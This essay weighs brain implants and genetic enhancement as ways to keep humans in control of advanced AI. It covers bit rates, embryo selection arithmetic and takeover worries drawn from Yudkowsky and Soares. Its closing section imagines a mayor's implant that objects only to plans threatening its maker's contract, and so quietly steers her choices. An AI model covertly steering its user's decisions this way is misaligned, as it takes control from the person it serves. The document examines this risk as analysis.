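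In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that if people and machines are separate species and both want to be dominant, they will fight. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". A merge would not have to involve surgery, since people might instead become very close friends with a chatbot. Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones were directing people's actions and search engines were determining their thoughts. Those examples give little reason to think that a merge would keep people in charge.

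Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. OpenAI, which he also runs, is helping to fund Merge Labs because it says such interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, according to its post *Investing in Merge Labs*.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes joining Conduit, a start-up training models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AI systems by thinking, and that these systems will feel like an extension of the user rather than a brilliant colleague the user struggles to keep up with.

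Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 4 December 2026 to work full-time on what McCoy calls Coevolution. In the resignation post, which Huffman (2026) quotes at length in *Coevolution*, McCoy warns that people are on course to live under the rule of kindly machines. McCoy calls this "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", where p(doom) is the usual slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, compares the warning to Alexis de Tocqueville's fear in 1840 that an authority that met all its citizens' needs would keep them in perpetual childhood.

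McCoy wants AI companies to slow down and thinks their voluntary slowdowns are inadequate. McCoy says we should "make ourselves smarter using neurotech first" and only then decide how far to let AI improve itself. McCoy finds it insane to think that the human mind has reached its ceiling. The mind probably does have room to improve, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to improve it with an implant.

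Musk's proposal would work only if people could exchange information with machines far faster than they do now. McCoy's could work even if people were still much slower than machines, as long as they had become wise enough to make one very important decision well.

### From an electrode to a moving cursor

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down after an accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying a total of 1,024 electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads connect to a device about the size of a quarter that sits in the skull.

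Neurons communicate by firing, which changes the voltage around them for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to a neuron picks up this change. As in Warwick's experiment, electronics amplify and filter the signal. The signal then goes by radio to a computer, which tracks how often each electrode detects a neuron firing.

The computer then has to convert the spikes into cursor movement. During calibration, the person watches a cursor move and imagines moving it, while software records which neurons fire more or less for each direction. Suppose one neuron fires 12 times a second at rest, 20 times when the person means to go right and 4 times when the person means to go left. The software might count each spike per second above the resting rate as half a centimetre per second of movement to the right, and each one below it as the same amount to the left. At 20 spikes a second,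 the neuron contributes 4 centimetres per second to the right. A single neuron fires too erratically to steer the cursor, so the software adds up the contributions of many.

A good decoder can make up for poor electrodes. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, many of the implant's electrode threads slipped out of his brain, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink changed how its software processed the remaining signals, and he became faster than before. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly attributes an experiment's success in getting a leg moving again to machine learning that could decode brain activity in real time, not to better electrodes.

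The decoder recovers only an intended movement. When Arbaugh plays chess, the implant does the job of a hand. It detects where he wants the cursor to go, but not why he prefers the bishop to the knight. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant doesn't cure paralysis or restore the person's own movement.

Speech implants work in much the same way, except that the electrodes usually sit in brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice. Software estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's speech trial has turned one patient's imagined speech into audio in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

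### Writing to the brain

To write to the brain, an implant sends current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. This is crude because neighbouring neurons often do different jobs and the current sets off many of them at once.

Engineers also need to know more to write information into the brain than to read it out. A decoder can learn that certain spikes go with moving right even if no one understands how the brain plans a movement. To send a message into the brain, engineers must either know which firing pattern would carry it or use an arbitrary pattern and let the person learn what it means, as Warwick learned to interpret the pulses in his arm.

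The method works best for the senses. Cochlear implants have given hearing to many deaf people by stimulating the auditory nerve with about twenty electrodes. This works because the nerve is arranged by pitch and the brain adapts well to a poor signal. Neuralink hopes to do something similar for sight with Blindsight, an implant that bypasses the eyes and stimulates the visual cortex. Neurotech Reports describes a new stimulation chip for it with 1,680 channels. If every channel produced its own spot of light, one chip would produce an image of about 41 by 41 dots. A blind person could use that image to avoid a doorpost but would struggle to read a newspaper.

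Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* reports that a blind domestic cat called Kaya has received a visual implant, and lists the human trial as upcoming.

Nobody knows how to write an idea or a skill into the brain. Engineers can find the place in the visual cortex that produces a particular spot of light by stimulating the cortex and asking the person where the light appeared. They can't do the same for knowledge of contract law, for example, because it has no single place in the brain. It presumably depends on connections among vast numbers of neurons, which differ from one lawyer to the next.

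### Patients and bit rates

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a trial called LINK. Silverman quotes the company as calling LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Even if LINK succeeds, Neuralink will need separate approval to sell the implant.

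Its rivals have treated fewer people. Synchron threads its electrodes into a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull but leaves them further from the neurons. In its US trial, the device caused no deaths or permanent increases in disability among the six participants over 12 months, and they could control cursors and Apple devices, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. Another company, Paradromics, has announced its first human implant.

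Companies compare their devices by bit rate, the amount of information sent each second. In the usual test, one cell in a grid lights up, the person moves the cursor there and clicks, and another cell lights up. The formula is:

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − incorrect) / time

*N* is the number of cells. The formula was first used for on-screen keyboards where one key deletes mistakes, so only *N* − 1 keys convey information. Each wrong click cancels a right one because undoing it would take another click.

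Suppose the grid has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 cells, and someone makes 50 right clicks and 2 wrong ones in 60 seconds. That is 48 net clicks, or 0.8 per second. Multiplying by log₂ 1,224, which is about 10.26, gives a bit rate of about 8.2 bits per second. Hurrying can lower the rate if it causes more errors, since 70 right clicks and 30 wrong ones in the same time would give only 6.8. On a grid of 36 larger cells, which are easier to hit, the original 50 right and 2 wrong clicks would give only 4.1.

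Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second early on and later 8.0. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several Neuralink participants have exceeded this range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move their hands, but brain surgery would give a healthy person roughly the same speed they already get from a mouse.

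The test also leaves out deciding what to select, the part of the job that matters most for keeping pace with AI. The computer picks the cell, and the person only has to hit it. At 8.2 bits per second, Ashby could have selected his plumber's number from the 50,000 in the telephone directory in about two seconds if he already knew which one it was.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a much higher rate for the company's own device, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It describes this as 10 to 20 times the rates in trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, an academic group. But the company got this result from sheep, by playing them sequences of notes and working out from their brain signals which notes they had heard. This shows that the hardware can carry a lot of information out of a brain, but not that any animal or person could produce 200 bits of deliberate choices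 per second.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think people can't come close to that. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second across a wide range of activities.

A fast typist conveys about 10 bits of information per second. Typing 120 words a minute, at five letters a word, produces 10 letters per second. Each letter adds only about one bit on average, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter from the text so far. Zheng and Meister did similar calculations for people playing Tetris, solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded and memorising packs of cards, and the results were mostly between 5 and 20 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, nearly all of which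 the brain discards.

In 2023 Willett and colleagues at Stanford, in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, used a brain implant to decode a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues, in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reached 97.5% accuracy with a man who conversed through his implant at about 32 words a minute.

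| Channel | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 words a minute, many wrong | Under 5.2 |
| Fast typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | About 150 words a minute | 12.5 |
| Neuralink's fastest cursor users | Clicks on a grid | Over 10 |

The last row uses a different measure because the cells in a grid are all equally likely, unlike words. Even so, the best implants are approaching what healthy people can already do with their hands and mouths.

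Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second whatever interface he used. They write that instead of using Neuralink's electrodes, "Musk could just use a telephone". They are also doubtful about sending raw images into a blind person's visual cortex. A computer could instead recognise the objects in a room and name them aloud, relying on the person's hearing, which already works.

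Hawking's own life gives some support to the view that slow communication doesn't imply slow thinking. By 2001 he was composing sentences with a hand switch at no more than about 15 words a minute, or a little over one bit per second. This was many times slower than his colleagues, yet he was still publishing physics.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, reject the estimate because it ignores the information the brain uses to control the body without conscious thought. Someone running over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what they see and feel, and a count of words or keystrokes includes none of this. Speech may also carry more information than the typing estimate implies. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimate that it carries about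 39 bits per second across 17 languages. But their calculation allowed for much less context than a listener has, and a syllable adds less information when context makes it easier to predict.

The objection about movement seems correct, and it suggests a use for implants that Zheng and Meister's telephone couldn't serve. A surgeon might control a four-armed robot as fluently as a runner controls two legs, using parts of the brain that work quickly and in parallel. But adjusting a bank's lending policy or choosing a research programme takes deliberation. For such decisions, which are the ones Warwick and McCoy worry about, the limit of some tens of bits per second looks fairly solid. Even if the true figure is 40 bits per second rather than 10, Musk's figure of a trillion is 25 billion times larger.

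Supporters of merging could reply that this counts only the whole brain's output. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two hemispheres, which communicate without words. With a similar link, an AI might work more like an extra brain region than a colleague on the telephone. Musk has described the goal in roughly these terms, as a digital layer on top of the brain's existing layers.

This is the most interesting reply to the slow-brain argument, and current evidence can't rule it out. But a thousand electrodes are far fewer than the 200 million fibres that connect the brain's hemispheres. The hemispheres also adapt to each other from before birth, whereas an adult brain would have to learn to use a machine trained on something else. If such a link worked, it would be hard to tell which part of the combined mind had made a decision.

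### What a faster connection could save

Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes, and for 5 of those minutes a human brain has to take part by reading results, weighing them and choosing. A machine can do the rest. However fast the machine becomes, the job will still take 5 minutes, so the whole can speed up at most 20-fold. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If *b* is the share of the original time that must pass through the brain, and the machine does everything else *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

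1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

When *b* is 0.05 and *s* is 100, the machine's part of the job falls from 95 minutes to 57 seconds, and the whole job runs 16.8 times faster. Making the machine another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only to 19.6 times.

An implant can shorten only the part of the five minutes that people spend moving information in and out of their heads. If they spend one minute reading and typing and four minutes thinking, a perfect interface would still leave the four minutes of thinking, and the maximum speedup would rise from 20-fold to 25-fold. An AI that did the whole job alone at 1,000 times human speed would finish in six seconds.

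The arithmetic also shows why implants help patients much more than healthy people. Before his operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. If tapping took 40 minutes of an hour's work and an implant cut that to 5, he would finish in 25 minutes. A healthy person with a keyboard would save much less, because thinking already takes up most of their time.

People can speed things up further by letting the machine do more of the thinking, which reduces *b*. To match the machine that is 1,000 times faster, they would have to cut their own part of the 100-minute job to less than six seconds. Bashkansky's vision of 2027 shows how this might happen. While making coffee, she briefly remembers what she wants to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day. Her headband passes this on, and the AI decides to update a chart before she shows it to the candidate. This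 saves her some typing, but the AI has made the decision for her.

The argument that brains are too slow is weaker when the aim is control rather than speed. A board of directors that meets once a month can control a company whose staff write more in a day than the board could read in a year. This is an example of Ashby's idea that a small selection can set off a larger one. A yes or no takes one bit, and a person at 10 bits per second can convey 600 bits in a minute, easily enough to stop a project or choose among a million plans.

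Like the bank manager who can stop loans without understanding the scores, people would struggle to know which plan to choose. A faster connection would give them more text from the machine without helping them understand it. An implant that improved judgement would solve this problem, and McCoy hopes for one, but none of the implants now in trials is designed to do that.

### The cyborg horse

Some of the strongest critics of merging as a way to keep up are as worried about AI as Musk and McCoy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that countries should stop its development. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the book's companion site, answers with a flat no and compares augmented people to cyborg horses in 1908, the year the Model T went on sale.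 A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep up with a racing car, but engineers would get fast cars long before fast cyborg horses, even if they had started on the horses twenty years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the tools implants would compete with are unusually hard to beat. People can already read information from the internet on screens, and the visual cortex absorbs words very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already thinks and believes, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores either. For output, keyboards and steering wheels are hard to improve on. Even if an implant let someone run ten computers at once by thought, an AI could run a million, ten thousand times faster.

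The comparison with horses is hard to fault as an argument about speed, but it is less fair as an argument about control, because a horse has no say in where a car goes. People might be more like drivers, who don't need to run as fast as the car to control it. But a driver still has to see the road and brake in time, so Wiener's warning about machines that finish acting before anyone understands what they are doing applies to drivers too.

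Another of McCoy's answers is that Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about "unrestrained AI progress", which McCoy wants to restrain. The cyborg horse might have kept up with cars if a law had held them to walking pace until the horses were ready. The disagreement is then smaller than it looks, since Yudkowsky and Soares also favour making people smarter, though to get through the danger rather than to race AI.

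The remaining question is how long AI development would have to wait for brain–computer interfaces. In 2004 a paralysed man with one of BrainGate's implants learned to move a cursor by thought. Neuralink received permission for its pivotal trial 22 years later, and its implant is still used to move a cursor, though it works much better and needs no cable through the skin. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis*, reports that Musk's hopes for the technology include helping people to walk and use their hands again. Those are medical goals, and enhancing healthy people would come later. Regulators would presumably want stronger evidence of safety before allowing brain surgery on healthy people.

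AI might shorten the wait. McCoy writes that there are already "brilliant AI minds to help us", and OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research. AI could well help with decoding signals and designing materials, but it can't shorten the several years of patient follow-up needed for an implant that someone will wear for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn in a footnote that if scientists began to work out how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might use half-finished discoveries before biologists could turn them into an implant.

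Interfaces that need no surgery could reach healthy people much sooner than implants, because a headband doesn't have to pass the same tests as an implanted electrode. Bashkansky's dates are optimistic, though, and she works for a company that would profit if they came true. If the headband works, it will mostly replace typing, but the skull blurs the brain's signals, so it has to rely more heavily on a model to predict what the user meant.

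McCoy's plan therefore needs AI to be slowed until someone invents an implant that improves judgement, tests it and gives it to enough of the people who make decisions about AI. Going by the history of cursor control, that could easily take twenty years, while Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Governments that held AI back for that long could also use the time to work on alignment and other ways of making people smarter.

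## Genetic routes to more intelligent humans

Yudkowsky and Soares, who compared augmented people to cyborg horses, still want far more funding for making people smarter. They hope augmented researchers could work out how to build superintelligence safely while a halt prevents anyone from building it.

The most developed proposals for increasing human intelligence are genetic. Parents can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, though the gain is small. The methods that might produce people as intelligent as Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind all depend on steps nobody has yet managed in humans.

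### Smarter people during a halt

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from their book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Unlike an alchemist's mistake, a mistake with superintelligence might wipe out humanity, so researchers could not learn from failed attempts in the usual way.

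Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve the problem for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do what the best researchers can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Augmented people would have much the same brains and emotions as the rest of us. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

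This assumes that intelligence brings that sort of judgement, and their two examples aren't encouraging. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people smarter than either, but nobody has met such a person, so they can only guess that one would have better judgement.

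The argument also depends on the halt, because augmented researchers would need years or decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan can't run alongside an AI race. They admit that the plan may not work and that people could reasonably fear a power grab by whoever builds superintelligence. They think that risk is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, though this would demand a lot of the institution.

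Smaller gains might still be useful. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same site, suggests that smarter people could design better treaties and laws. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would weaken one of the main reasons for rushing to build AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplifying human intelligence, sets a more exact target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), aiming for many people seven standard deviations above the average. On the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, that is an IQ of 205. If scores followed the bell curve that far, about one person in a trillion would reach it, and a trillion is more than a hundred times the world's population.

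### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and chooses which embryo to transfer. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Suppose three variants are worth 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.7. Real scores use thousands of variants, and researchers estimate their effects by comparing the DNA and test results of huge numbers of people.

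The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing at random, is:

*E*(*n*) × *σ* × *r*

*E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. *σ* is the spread among sibling embryos in the genetic part of intelligence, and *r* is the score's accuracy, measured as its correlation with that genetic part among siblings.

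The variance of IQ in the population is 15², or 225. If half of it is genetic, the genetic variance is 112.5. Among siblings it is about half that, or 56.25, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With a perfect genetic score, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) reached the same figure in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. They expected the effects of embryo selection alone over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

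Real scores are much less accurate, and the usual way of testing them makes them look more accurate than they are. Lin (2026) points out in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that most studies compare unrelated people. A score may then partly reflect family advantages, such as money or well-educated parents. Embryos from one couple would share all of those advantages, so a fair test compares siblings.

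The strongest published score comes from a company that uses it commercially. In tests on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings, a person one standard deviation higher on the score was about 0.45 standard deviations higher in intelligence, or 6.75 IQ points. Siblings' scores are about 0.71 times as spread out as the population's, so one standard deviation among siblings corresponds to about 4.8 points. Dividing this by 7.5 gives an *r* of 0.64.

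| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with the strongest published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.6 points |

The 0.45 includes a correction for the crude tests the siblings took, one of which had only 13 questions. The correction is reasonable, because genes affect a person's ability, not their luck on a short test. Without it, the estimated gain from ten embryos is 5.8 points, based on the larger group of siblings. A bigger worry is that the company has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't check the score's accuracy.

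People who disagree about embryo selection estimate similar gains from it. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from a predictor by the company Herasight at 6 to 9 IQ points. The sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates about 6 from ten embryos, even with the best possible polygenic predictor. The writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated an upper limit of 9 for scores based on common variants. Nucleus Genomics, another company, projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random choice is half that, about 7.

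Many couples will gain less, because ten usable embryos is a lot, particularly for older women, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data came from them. The company's score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the second group was small. A gain of three to seven points seems realistic, but no child chosen this way is old enough for anyone to check.

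A small gain in average IQ can matter more at the extremes. According to Martschenko and Trejo (2026), Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, said people would be interested in a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An increase of that size is arithmetically plausible, since moving the average from 100 to 107.4 raises the share of children above 130 from 2.3% to 6.6%.

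Embryo selection does much less for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. If a million children were each selected from ten embryos, about 230 would have an IQ above 160, compared with 32 without selection. By the same bell curve, the world already has about 250,000 such people, and they haven't solved alignment.

### Repeating the selection in cultured cells

Choosing from more embryos soon stops helping much, because the best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above the average as the best of ten. Selecting the best, breeding from them and selecting again is more efficient. *Iterated embryo selection* traces this idea to Carl Shulman in 2009. A laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the cycle. Several generations would pass in the laboratory before any child was born. Three rounds with ten embryos each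 could give up to 3 × 1.54, or 4.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for one round with 1,000. The later rounds would give somewhat less, because each round reduces the variation.

Benson-Tilsen also describes ways of selecting parts of a genome. A parent has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, often a mixture of the two. A child's genome therefore results from 46 random choices, 23 from each parent. If a laboratory could pick the better copy every time, the gains would all add up. Random differences partly cancel out, so the spread among siblings grows only with the square root of the number of choices. If the 46 choices matter about equally, the total gain is roughly 0.8 × √46, or 5.4 standard deviations among siblings. With the strongest published score, that is about 26 IQ points. To gain as much by choosing among whole embryos, a couple would need more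 than ten million.

In a third method, iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory would repeatedly put cells through meiosis, the cell division that shuffles chromosomes and halves their number, and select the best cells each time. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. He assumes that the score captures about a ninth of the variation in IQ, so IQ would rise by only a third (the square root of a ninth) as many standard deviations as the score. A gain of ten standard deviations in the score would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

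For an average couple, a gain of 50 points would mean a child with an IQ of 150, well short of 205. A more accurate genetic score or very bright parents would close some of the gap. But the scores are based on data from people in the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed.

Benson-Tilsen considers the epigenome the main bottleneck. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that help determine which genes are active in the embryo. A lab-grown cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks won't develop into a healthy baby. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this route. Benson-Tilsen says that giving a human cell the right marks is an unsolved problem.

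### Editing embryos and adults

Scientists first reported using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on human embryos in 2015. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR to try to repair a gene that can cause blindness, the repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost a whole chromosome (Zimmer, 2026).

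Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In 2026 two groups used it on human embryos for research, not to start a pregnancy. Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, switched off one gene to learn what it does. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, reports that Egli's group edited genes that affect cholesterol and haemoglobin without the large chromosome damage that CRISPR had caused.

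The editor still sometimes changed DNA in the wrong places, and some embryos were mosaics, in which only some cells carried the edit. Mosaics are a particular problem because a clinic tests only a few cells, which may not match the rest. Egli said of editing embryos for patients, "It is currently not possible to do so safely" (AZoLifeSciences, *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development*, 2026). Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

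Editing embryos for higher intelligence would be far harder than correcting a disease caused by one faulty gene. If each edit added a tenth of a point, a gain of 50 points would take 500 edits. Even if each edit had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious harm, about 39% of the embryos would be seriously harmed. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. Selection can use a variant that merely tends to be inherited with the causal one because both are on the same chromosome, but editing that variant would not affect intelligence.

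A laboratory could avoid some of this by editing stem cells, reading their DNA and using only the ones without errors. But it would then have to turn a stem cell into an embryo, which brings back the problem of the epigenome.

Editing the brain cells of adults would not require altering embryos or waiting for children to grow up, and adults can consent. In 2025 customised base-editing molecules cured a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). But that treatment only had to correct one fault in the liver, which readily takes up such drugs. Editing for intelligence would require many changes in billions of brain cells, which are much harder to reach. Benson-Tilsen thinks the gain would be at most two or three standard deviations, even on an optimistic estimate, because many of the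 relevant genes have their effect before adulthood and the best years for learning have passed.

| Route | Possible gain | Furthest result in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | About 3 to 7 points | On sale to parents |
| Repeated selection in cultured cells | 50 points or more | No births |
| Editing embryos for intelligence | Unknown | He's twins in 2018, with edits unrelated to intelligence |
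| Editing adult brains for intelligence | 30 to 45 points at best | Nothing for intelligence; a baby with a genetic disorder cured in 2025 |

### Twenty years of growing up

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. If the work on stem cells and the epigenome takes another ten years, the first strongly augmented people will turn 20 in about 2057, and will then need several years to learn the field. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2024 that there was probably enough time, but that now looks right only if governments stop AI development for thirty years or more.

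A halt that long is conceivable. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested bombs since then. With superintelligence, a single violation might be enough to cause disaster. Benson-Tilsen tells people who would rather concentrate on the halt that delay helps only if it leads to a way out, and he thinks smarter people are the only way out. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking for others as well, which seems wiser.

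Augmentation could also make things worse if the halt failed, because some of the new geniuses might use their ability to build AI instead of making it safe. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) asks whether amplifying human intelligence raises or lowers the risk from AI. He expects it to lower the risk, but invites counterarguments and acknowledges that he might persuade himself to abandon the work.

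### Side effects, fairness and the law

If a simple genetic change made people smarter with no drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen accepts this argument but thinks there are ways around it. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce, but is hardly one now. The company behind the strongest published score looked for harmful side effects across 20 psychological traits, including symptoms of autism, and found mostly favourable associations. This is reassuring for a gain of seven IQ points, but is little evidence that a gain of a hundred would be safe.

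USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study in which choosing among ten embryos for health mostly reduced the risk of disease by very small and uncertain amounts. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless.

The public is more relaxed about embryo screening. Dolan (2026) reports in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* that 61% of people in a study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

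Philip Ball, a science writer, calls choosing embryos this way eugenics (*There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, 2026). Defenders usually answer that twentieth-century eugenicists used state power, with forced sterilisation and worse, whereas parents now decide for themselves. That is an important difference, but parents may not feel free to refuse. Fechtel argues that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life (*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, 2026). A couple who dislike embryo screening might still pay for it if they expect their child's classmates to have been screened.

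Some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford, as D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring*. Governments could pay for everyone to have access, as many do for vaccines. But people without European ancestry would still gain less as long as the scores work less well for them.

Children can't consent to genetic enhancement beforehand. No child consents to their genes or chooses their school either, but Yudkowsky and Soares's plan adds an unusual burden, because its children would grow up knowing why people had made them so clever. Some might prefer music to research. A decent programme would have to let them choose it, so it would need many more children than it needed researchers.

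Of the genetic routes to higher intelligence, embryo selection offers the smallest gains and faces the fewest legal restrictions. Companies in the United States openly sell predictions of an embryo's intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus is one of them. British clinics may test embryos for serious inherited conditions but may not select them for intelligence.

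Editing faces much stricter rules. Since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and British law forbids it too. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. France's bioethics law is due for an update that could change the rules for research on embryos and stem cells, according to *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026). Even where research is allowed, the stronger methods would also need separate permission to start a pregnancy.

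## Who decides inside an augmented human

A person whose high IQ comes from embryo selection still thinks with only a human brain. If an implant helped a person reason, part of the thinking behind each decision would happen in a device that a company built and might still be able to change. No implant now in trials reasons for its user. But even if engineers built one that let people keep pace with AI, those people might not be the ones making the decisions.

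### A mayor and her implant

Imagine a mayor who chooses each month among 1,024 plans for spending the city's repair budget. In Ashby's terms, choosing one of 1,024 equally likely plans is a selection of 10 bits. She can share that selection with an implant in different ways:

- Implant supplies 1%: The mayor picks a plan. The implant objects about once in 77 decisions, and she then picks another.
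- Implant supplies 50%: The implant cuts the 1,024 plans to 32, and the mayor picks one of those. Each step is a selection of 5 bits.
- Implant supplies 99%: The implant picks a plan. The mayor rejects about one in 77.

An answer that is nearly always the same carries little information. If the chance of an objection is *p*, the answer carries an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. If *p* is 1/77, that is 0.1 bits, or 1% of the 10 bits.

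We can find out whose wishes settle the outcome by checking whether the city's spending changes when the mayor's wishes do. If she comes to care more about schools than roads, and the implant objects to only 1% of her plans, the spending will match her new wishes almost every month. But even rare objections can matter a great deal. If the implant objects only to plans that would end its maker's contract with the city, the maker gets its way on the decision it cares about most.

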